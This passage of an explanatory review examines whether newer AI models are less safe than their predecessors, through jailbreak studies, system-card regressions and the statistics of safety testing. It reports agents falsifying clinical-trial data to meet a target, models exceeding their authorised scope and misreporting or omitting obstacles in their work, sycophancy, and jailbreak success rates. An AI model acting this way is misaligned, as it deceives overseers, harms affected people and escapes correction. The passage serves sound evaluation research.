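| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 39% → 34% |

The paper describes these changes as +8% for GPT, +10% for Claude, −7% for Pixtral and −5% for Qwen. These are percentage points, so Claude's attack success rate more than doubled. The changes also differed between text and image prompts. GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o on text but much less safe on images, while Qwen's improvement came entirely from prompts with images.

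Seventeen people rated the first set of answers and twelve rated the second, so some of the change may reflect differences in how strict the raters were. A stricter second panel cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would have raised the rates for Pixtral and Qwen too. Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between prompts. Its estimates support the rise on images for GPT and Claude and the fall on text for GPT, but show little change for Claude on text. The fit did not fully converge, so these estimates are less reliable.

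The paper also gives conflicting figures for the older models. One passage gives GPT-4o's attack success rate on text as 4.3%, but the appendix table gives it as 30%. If the lower figure is correct, GPT-5 is much less safe than GPT-4o on text, rather than slightly safer.

Another comparison of the same two GPT models found a large improvement on text. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) used Chinese prompts that forced models to respond to harmful multiple-choice questions. Across seven test conditions, attacks succeeded 13% to 86% of the time against GPT-4o and 1% to 12% of the time against GPT-5, with margins of error of at most six points. GPT-5 may be safer than GPT-4o against some attacks and less safe against others, so neither study is enough to call the whole model a regression.

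### Agents that break rules to meet a target

A model can also become less safe in ways that have little to do with refusal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent will break rules to reach a performance target. The user never asks for anything openly harmful. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but the database contains only 30. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients to make them qualify.

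The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each in two versions. One version orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only makes clear that a lot depends on it. Four language models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as an intentional violation. The researchers ran old and new models from nine product families on the same scenarios.

| Family | Old model's violation rate | New model's violation rate | Change in points | 95% interval |
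|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
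| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Five successors broke the rules less often and four more often, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would produce. But average severity, on the scale from 0 to 5, fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini and rose clearly only for Grok. GLM's average severity roughly halved, from 1.96 to 0.92, even though its violation rate barely changed.

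The four graders were the new GPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini models from the table, so the researchers excluded each grader's scores for its own runs. Including those scores would lower GPT-5.5's violation rate to 17.5%, still above GPT-5.1's 6.3%.

The result for GPT provides little evidence about whether GPT-5.5 is more willing to help someone build a weapon, because a model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still falsify data to complete a harmless one. The result does show that a safety regression can appear in a test where no user is trying to cause harm, and a benchmark of refusals would not detect it.

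### Evidence that newer models are safer

Studies covering many models over several years mostly find improvement. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The models dated from January 2024 to April 2026. The rank correlation between release date and the rate of harmful responses was −0.61, so newer models tended to be safer. The correlation was −0.40 among proprietary models and −0.46 among models with public weights, so a change in the mix of the two does not fully explain the trend.

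The researchers also rewrote every instruction as a harmless one, to check whether the safer models were just refusing everything. Across all 72 models, harmful responses had almost no correlation with over-refusal. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the safer models refused more harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. Part of the safety gain in those families may therefore come from greater general caution.

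A correlation of −0.61 still allows many regressions. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the newer of two randomly chosen models would be safer in about 72% of pairs, or about 64% among proprietary models alone. Nakao and Takemoto found that harmful responses declined consistently for Claude and GPT but followed a less regular pattern for Gemini and Qwen.

*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found a similar trend for disguised requests. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. The test may overstate the newer models' resistance, because developers can train them against attacks that are already public. Franco's results fit this explanation. Fixed disguises such as encoded text succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while tree search, which adapts to the model's answers, succeeded in 5% to 9%.

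Professional attackers are a better test of this because they can invent new methods. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many harmful requests. Computer Weekly reported that the time its testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations. The institute still bypassed every system it tested. Its tests cover developers' safeguards in general, so the increase may partly reflect better filters around the model.

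Progress is also uneven between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. If the strength of safeguards depends mostly on effort, as the institute and the speaker both concluded, a company that spends less on safety for its next release could end up with weaker safeguards even while the industry as a whole improves.

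### Regressions hidden between versions and within averages

A long-term improvement can also hide a temporary regression. Comparing only Gemma 2 with Gemma 4 would show the attack success rate falling from 19.0% to 12.3% but miss the rise to 33.7% in between.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found the same problem in code security, a different property from refusal. They tested 32 models from seven families, covering three successive versions of each family and including smaller models where available. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another attacked it to see whether it was secure.

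For each model, the researchers estimated the share of tasks on which 50 attempts would produce at least one working program but none that was also secure. In three model families, this share rose in the middle version and then fell.

| Family | Middle version compared with first | Newest version compared with first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +7.4 points | −3.3 points, not significant |
| Z.ai | +4.2 points | −7.7 points |
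| Moonshot | +3.6 points | no significant change |

A study that tested only the first and last versions would have missed all three dips. Allowing only one attempt per task would also have missed them, because the gap for single attempts did not change significantly in the middle versions. Qwen's dip may have occurred partly because its middle version was a specialised coding model that did not reason before answering, unlike the general models before and after it.

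Averages hid other losses. In every family, the newest main model wrote more secure working code than the first, but OpenAI's newest models sometimes wrote programs that read beyond the memory set aside for them, a mistake its first models never made in these tests. In Mitra's results, Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall, but attacks seeking misinformation succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 17% on Gemma 2. Conversely, Fable 5.1 was less safe than Fable 5 overall, but tree search aimed at child-safety harms succeeded about half as often (5.5% against 10.2%).

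Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend testing at least three versions and comparing each one with its predecessor for every type of weakness. This makes dips easier to find, but when there are many small categories, some apparent regressions will be due to chance.

### Why these comparisons cannot identify the cause

A new version usually differs from the old one in many ways. Gemma 3 was larger than Gemma 2 and the first generation to accept images. Mitra suggests that adding image support may have disrupted earlier safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four, so image support does not necessarily make a model less safe. Other possible causes are a different mixture of training data, changes to preference optimization, and greater capability, which could give the attack search more to exploit. Mitra could not test these explanations without details of how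 Google trained the models.

A company that offers its model as an online service can also change its filters, hidden instructions or default settings when it launches a new version, and outsiders usually see only the final answer. When Fable 5 returned an empty reply, for example, Franco could not tell whether the model had declined to answer or a filter had blocked its answer.

A company may also reduce refusals deliberately. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors. The developers may have accepted some extra harmful answers so that the models would refuse fewer harmless requests. Ford and colleagues, Mitra, and Franco did not test harmless requests, so their results cannot show whether users gained anything. Developers' own before-and-after scores sometimes cover both harmful and harmless requests.

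Selection by capability score is even harder to detect, because outsiders never see the candidates the company rejected. A successor can be less safe than its predecessor even if the company chose the safest candidate it had. Better safety training for all the candidates can also offset the choice of a less safe one, so that a comparison with the predecessor shows no regression.

Li, Fung and colleagues suggest that the small Qwen model may have got worse because its developer's strong push for capability left less room for safety training. They present this as speculation, and the interval for that pair of versions runs from an improvement of 11.8 points to a regression of 21.2, so the model may not have got worse. They also state that their benchmark cannot support claims about the effects of training.

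*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) comes closest to linking user preference with risk across versions of one product. It tested models on ordinary tasks, such as translation, that involved harmful text. Among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, those that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena were also riskier. Selection by user preference could produce this pattern, but three versions would line up this way by chance one time in six. The order of release also does not fit simple selection by user preference, because OpenAI followed the highest-ranked version, from June 2023, with the lowest-ranked and safest of the three in November.

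## Safety regressions recorded by developers

Developers, unlike outsiders, can compare all their candidates and test a model without its filters. Some record regressions in system cards, where they report a model's safety tests at release. A recorded regression supports the argument that selection makes models less safe only if the model became worse at refusing harmful requests because the developer chose by capability or popularity. It also matters whether the developer knew before release and what it did about the problem.

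### OpenAI's production benchmarks

Much of the recent record comes from OpenAI, which published a card every month from July to November 2026. It calls its main safety tests Production Benchmarks. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced them because its earlier "Standard" tests had become relatively saturated, with models passing so many of the prompts that scores had little room to rise. The new tests use difficult conversations that resemble real ones and are built around cases that OpenAI's models were not yet handling well.

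The score is the share of conversations in which the model's output does not break OpenAI's policies, so a safe, helpful reply counts the same as a refusal. Because OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards, the scores measure the model's own behaviour. A score of 80% means that the model failed a fifth of a deliberately hard set, not a fifth of everyday conversations.

Building a test from old failures also favours new models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, but have only 40 failures in common. If the developer makes a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 60%. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but a fall in score on such a test is usually stronger evidence of a real change in safety than a rise of the same size.

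OpenAI acknowledges this effect for one of the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to refuse less often than the new one. To check that the new model also resisted attacks unlike those in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model not used in that training.

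The tests also change from card to card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) merges the "hate" and "harassment" tests and renames "violence" as "gore". Each new card includes fresh scores for some older models, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare them with scores from previous cards. Readers can therefore check for regressions only against the older models that OpenAI chose to include in the same table.

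### The August 2026 update to ChatGPT

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's everyday model, with two versions of GPT-5.6. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, and free users got the smaller Luna. The table shows how often each model stayed within policy on some of the hard tests. In the simulated self-harm conversations, another model plays a user over many turns, and the figure is the share of the tested model's messages that were acceptable.

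| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Simulated self-harm conversations | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Violent crime | 90.1% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
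| Non-violent crime | 93.4% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

Between the June version and Sol, the score fell by 6.2 points on gore, 5.6 on sexual content and 6.6 in the self-harm conversations. This means disallowed answers to the sexual prompts rose from 3.0% to 8.6%, and unacceptable messages in the self-harm conversations tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI reports all three score drops as statistically significant.

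Luna did better on the Production Benchmarks, where its only significant change was an improvement on gore. Its score in the self-harm conversations also fell, by 5.6 points, but OpenAI comments only on Sol's drop.

OpenAI does not give the number of conversations in each category, and some sets may be so small that the test could miss a real regression. On extremism, for example, Sol scored 90.6% against 94.3% for the June version, and the company found no significant difference. Those scores would fit a set of 53 conversations, in which case Sol failed two more than the June version.

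The losses were only partly about refusal. Sol more often wrote gore and sexual content that it should have declined or toned down. A lower score on self-harm conversations, however, could reflect worse judgement rather than greater willingness to comply, because a flat refusal may itself be a poor answer. Sol did not differ significantly from the June version on prompts about violent and non-violent crime, which are the closest in these tests to the requests in most studies of refusal. It also resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent models, though OpenAI calls that test "directional rather than definitive".

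#### Which older version to compare with

Sol looks worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant but better than the original version. It scored higher than the original by 16.1 points on gore, 7.8 on sexual content and 6.2 in the self-harm conversations. The June version is the right baseline for measuring what changed for users in August, because it was the one in service. The original had itself regressed on gore, scoring 20.8 points below GPT-5.3 Instant, and the May update recovered most of that loss.

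Any claim that OpenAI traded safety for capability also depends on which model Sol is compared with. Sol's health scores were much higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's, as these results on four versions of OpenAI's HealthBench test show. The scores run from 0 to 100, and OpenAI adjusted them so that longer answers do not score higher just for their length.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
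| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 |

Sol also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts. The health table has a single column for GPT-5.5 Instant, with no separate figures for the May and June updates. If that column describes the original version, health and the three safety scores all improved over the same period. The card does not show how much the health scores changed between June and August, when the safety scores fell.

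#### OpenAI's explanation and response

OpenAI published the card the day it released Sol, so it knew about the regressions at release. It added a system-level safeguard to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users, and it further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes to be under 18. It does not mention a new safeguard against gore for adults.

OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm during online experiments, in which real users try the new model. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Online results better represent what users experience, but conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary traffic and OpenAI gave no figures for the experiments, so readers cannot tell how small an increase the experiments could have detected.

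A forecast from July suggests that the worse result on sexual content was not limited to one set of hard prompts. Before releasing the first version of Sol, OpenAI had it respond to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and used an automatic grader to label the responses. The company predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses compared with GPT-5.5, while disallowed responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the model still met its safety standard. The evidence is modest because OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing several categories at once. The July version of Sol also differs from the August one.

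The August card gives no cause for the regressions. GPT-5.5 Instant may have improved over two rounds of updates, and a model from a new family may not have inherited all the improvements. If OpenAI used these benchmarks to guide the updates, the June scores might also be somewhat inflated. Selection by capability or user preference could also have caused the regressions, but the card describes the training data in only a few general sentences and mentions no other candidate models, so it neither supports nor rules out that explanation.

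### GPT-6 Luna and the tests for younger users

OpenAI has a separate set of tests for users under 18, for whom its policies are stricter. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.4% on the hard prompts about sexual content in these tests. GPT-6 Luna, which replaced it for free users in October, reportedly scored 90.4%. On those figures, the share of disallowed answers rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%.

This comparison is less reliable than the one for Sol. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it ran the under-18 tests with its protections for younger users in place. It did not mention this in the August card. If the two Luna scores come from tests with different settings, some of the gap may be due to the settings rather than the models.

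OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October release, covers under-18 safety separately from jailbreaks. Results on other tests improved. According to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the card by 鲍, both GPT-6 models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, however many attempts the attacker made. GPT-6 Sol's score for safely refusing the most dangerous biological and chemical requests rose from 95.4% to 98.0%, and Luna's results in this area also improved. In tests of whether a model obeys warnings, GPT-6 Luna got around restrictions in 15.9% of cases, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

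Luna may have become harder to jailbreak but less safe for teenagers. Even if the reported figure is right, it is not enough to determine why Luna's score fell or whether another candidate would have done better.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

Between the two Luna releases, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, because it had fallen short on safety. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* gave the same explanation.

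The details come from press interviews with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, rather than a system card. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the combination potentially dangerous, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is hard to correct.

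Neither evaluation measures refusal, but the case shows that a developer can stop a release because of a poor safety result instead of choosing by capability alone. OpenAI has not published the model's capability scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much performance the company gave up by stopping the release.

It is also unclear how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released in July. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still no worse than Sol. The July card had recorded a similar regression, with GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though the rates remained low. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the scores and the pass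 mark, nobody outside the company can say whether the later regression was larger or the standard had become stricter.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two failings. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the company was right to withhold the model, although the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Barez called for independent oversight of such decisions, and Jackson argued that a private company should not make them.

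### Weaker jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting the regression plainly and describes it as partly mitigated.

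GPT-6.2 is the closest of OpenAI's 2026 cases to the loss that the argument about selection predicts. OpenAI measured a fall in refusal robustness and acted on it. GPT-6.2 was more capable and at first easier to jailbreak, but this does not show that one caused the other, and the summary gives no reason for the change. The previous model in the series, GPT-6 Astra, was both more capable and harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

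Moving the refusal boundary can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Readers would need results on both harmful and harmless requests, from before and after the adjustment, to tell whether it repaired the regression or only made the model more cautious. OpenAI had reported such a comparison for GPT-6 Astra, which handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones.

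Both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might not mention that it could not run part of a program. A similar problem was one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI judged the GPT-6.2 models fit for release. This may be because the problem was less severe in GPT-6.2, or because GPT-6.1 Astra also did badly on an evaluation of whether it stayed within its authority.

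### Cases in which the developer named a cause

OpenAI's 2026 system cards report safety regressions without explaining the causes, but for three 2025 models, developers explained them at least in part.

#### GPT-4o and the preferences of users

Of all developers, OpenAI has come closest to admitting that it selected a model by popularity, in its explanation of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published the detailed explanation on 2 May.

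According to that explanation, OpenAI's offline tests had looked good. In an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. It released the new version because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

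The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

OpenAI thus helped create the flaw by training on user preference, and let it through by relying on user preference again when deciding whether to release the model. This is good evidence that popularity can outweigh a safety concern, but it differs from the selection problem. OpenAI was choosing between a new version and the model already in service, not picking the most popular of many candidates. Its account also deals with flattery and harmful encouragement, not with whether the model refused dangerous requests.

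After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the following year is consistent with that promise.

#### Gemini 2.5 Flash and following instructions

In spring 2025, Google reported that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two of its automated safety tests, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for image prompts. The tests measure how often a model's replies break Google's policies. Google did not give the violation rate for either model.

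Google attributed part of the regression to false positives, in which the grader marks an acceptable answer as a violation. It also acknowledged that the model sometimes produced violating content when a user explicitly asked for it. Google described a tension between following instructions on sensitive topics and avoiding violations. This suggests a real trade-off, because capability benchmarks reward following instructions, and a model that does this better may also comply more often when it should not.

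The explanation does not show that selection caused the regression. Google did not report its other candidates' scores for instruction following or safety, or say why it kept this one. The company disclosed the regression before the model's general release, but after developers could already use the preview.

#### Claude Opus 4 and the missing dataset

Anthropic recorded a more serious failure to refuse in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Early versions of Opus 4 were too willing to obey harmful system prompts, which are instructions that an operator, such as a business, gives a model before the user's conversation begins. When instructed this way, they would help with dangerous activities, including planning terrorist attacks.

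Anthropic found this during testing and traced part of it to an accident. It had prepared fine-tuning examples to teach the model to resist such prompts but left them out of training. After further rounds of training, Anthropic considered the problem largely fixed in the released version.

The accident supports one step in the argument, that leaving out examples that teach refusal can seriously weaken a model's safety. It also shows how much a candidate and the finished model can differ in safety. It is not a case of selection by capability, because it had nothing to do with benchmark scores, or a regression between public versions, because the early candidates were never released.

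### What developers leave out

These cases are not a fair sample of all safety regressions, because a regression enters the record only if a developer tests for it, notices it and publishes it. OpenAI accounts for most of the cases partly because it publishes system cards often and includes older models in its tables. A company that ran fewer tests or published no comparisons would appear to have a better record, even if its models had regressed more often.

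Some models are released without a system card. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025 and said that the model was not at the frontier of capability. That reason makes sense if a card is meant only to assess new dangers from more capable models. But readers may also want to know whether a model refuses less reliably than its predecessor, and that regression can occur in a model of any capability.

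Withholding a model can also leave a gap in the public record. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, which leaves its clearest decision to put safety ahead of a launch among its least documented. A failed candidate's scores would be particularly useful to researchers studying how models are selected.

Published cards leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the size of a regression. OpenAI's August card has no confidence intervals or sample sizes for the Production Benchmarks, although the September card gives intervals for a set of jailbreaks. Cards can also change after publication. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. It also revised some alignment evaluations and removed a comparison chart that it thought might confuse readers. It recorded these changes in a log that readers can see.

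The largest gap in developers' records is in how they chose between models. OpenAI explained a release decision in its account of GPT-4o but did not give the scores of competing candidates. Its system cards from July to September 2026 do not describe the choice, although they include safety scores.

| Case | What got worse | Was it refusal? | Did the developer know before release? | Response | Does the record show that selection was the cause? |
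|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and harmful encouragement | No | Testers had doubts, but no release test measured it | Rollback | In part: user preference decided the release and also influenced training |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, spring 2025 | Policy violations in replies to text and images | Partly | Yes, but the preview was already available | Google blamed false positives in part | No, though Google described a tension with following instructions |
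| Early Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Obedience to harmful system prompts | Yes | Yes | Further training before release | No, an accident left out safety data |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm conversations | Partly | Yes | A filter for sexual content, age restrictions and monitoring | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Honesty about its actions and staying within its authority | No | Yes | OpenAI withheld the model | No |
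| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | Sexual content in under-18 tests, reportedly | Partly | Probably | General protections for younger users | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Jailbreak resistance and reporting of obstacles | Yes, for jailbreaks | Yes | Adjusted refusal boundaries | No |

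## How reliably safety tests detect a regression

How large a loss a safety test can miss, which OpenAI's August card leaves unclear, depends first on the number of prompts.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version answers a share p₁ of harmful prompts safely and the new version a share p₂. If each version gets its own random set of prompts, the number needed per version is roughly

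n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would report a difference between two equally safe versions 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For a fall from 97% to 95%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 prompts per version. Detecting a fall from 97% to 90% takes about 190 prompts per version.

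Most public safety benchmarks are too small to reliably detect a halving of the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test suites to detect this change. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect it 18.7% of the time, and AdvBench, with 520, 22.6% of the time. The largest suite, with 2,100 questions, would detect it 59.3% of the time. A standard two-sided test needs about 4,700 prompts per model version for 80% power, whether the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% or rises from 0.5% to 1%. Kaur assumed the 1% rate. The same suites have more power on harder prompts, which draw more failures, and half of them have enough when the rate is 8%.

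Testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a regression. In an invented example, the old version answers 970 of 1,000 prompts safely and the new one answers 950 safely.

| | New version safe | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 940 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 20 |

The versions behave differently on only 40 prompts. The other 960 carry no information about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for a different kind of benchmark. McNemar's test therefore looks only at how the 40 split. If the versions were equally safe, the split would be about even, and one as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. With this much overlap in failures, about 780 shared prompts give 80% power, roughly half as many as with separate sets.

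*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar saving on a public capability leaderboard, where pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that three of five common formulas and calculators give about half the correct number if the user multiplies the figure for separate samples by one minus the correlation between the models' results.

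All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If each template produces ten prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1.9. A test with 1,500 prompts then provides about as much information as one with 790 independent prompts.

### What zero failures can show

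A model can pass a safety test without a single failure and still sometimes give harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the chance that it gives none in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 prompts can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

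If a model answers n prompts without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that is about 0.6%. A perfect score is therefore useful evidence if the developer is worried about a failure rate of 1%, but not if one harmful answer in a thousand would be unacceptable, because a model with that rate would still get through all 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time.

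### Why "no significant difference" does not show equal safety

With 300 separate prompts per version, a test would detect the fall from 97% to 95% only about a quarter of the time. The developer would usually find no statistically significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the versions are equally safe. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result can occur either because the versions perform equally or because the test is too small to detect a difference.

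In a non-inferiority test, the developer has to show that the new version is not meaningfully less safe than the old one. The developer chooses a margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice, then calculates a 95% interval for the change in safety. The new version passes only if the interval rules out a loss as large as the margin. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that regulators require the same in medical trials of this kind.

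Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. In each row of this invented example, the old version answers 97% of prompts safely and the new one 96.5%.

| Shared prompts | Only new version fails | Only old version fails | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant difference? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 3 | −3.1 to +2.1 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | −1.7 to +0.7 | No | Yes |
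| 10,000 | 200 | 150 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 prompts, the new version fails because it might be three points worse, even though the difference is not statistically significant. With 10,000 prompts, it is almost certainly a little less safe, but it passes because the loss is within the margin.

A 2-point margin allows harmful answers to rise from 3% to 5% of prompts, an increase of two thirds. A stricter margin requires more prompts. If two versions are equally safe and differ on 3.5% of prompts, the test needs about 690 shared prompts to give the new version an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 2,740 with a 1-point margin. Losses can also add up, because five successive releases could each lose almost two points and still pass. Comparing every release with the same older version prevents this.

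*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated how often different release rules let a worse model through. The tolerance was 2 points, and the new model was 2.2 points worse in one category. In simulations with more than one category, it was 8 points better in each of the others. Each category had 512 examples.

| Rule | Worse model released, 1 category | Worse model released, 32 categories |
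|---|---|---|
| Release if every measured loss is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| Release unless a loss is significantly beyond the tolerance | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Release only if the model passes a non-inferiority test in every category | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The model was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so these mistaken releases would do little extra harm. The simulation still shows that the middle rule is weak, because a developer who collects less data is less likely to find a significant loss and therefore more likely to release the model.

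### Many categories and many candidates

Developers usually test several kinds of harm separately. If a tester looks for regressions in 20 independent categories at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence in each category, for example by lowering the level to 0.25% (5% divided by 20). This reduces false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss, which is why the middle rule in the simulation did even worse with 32 categories than with one.

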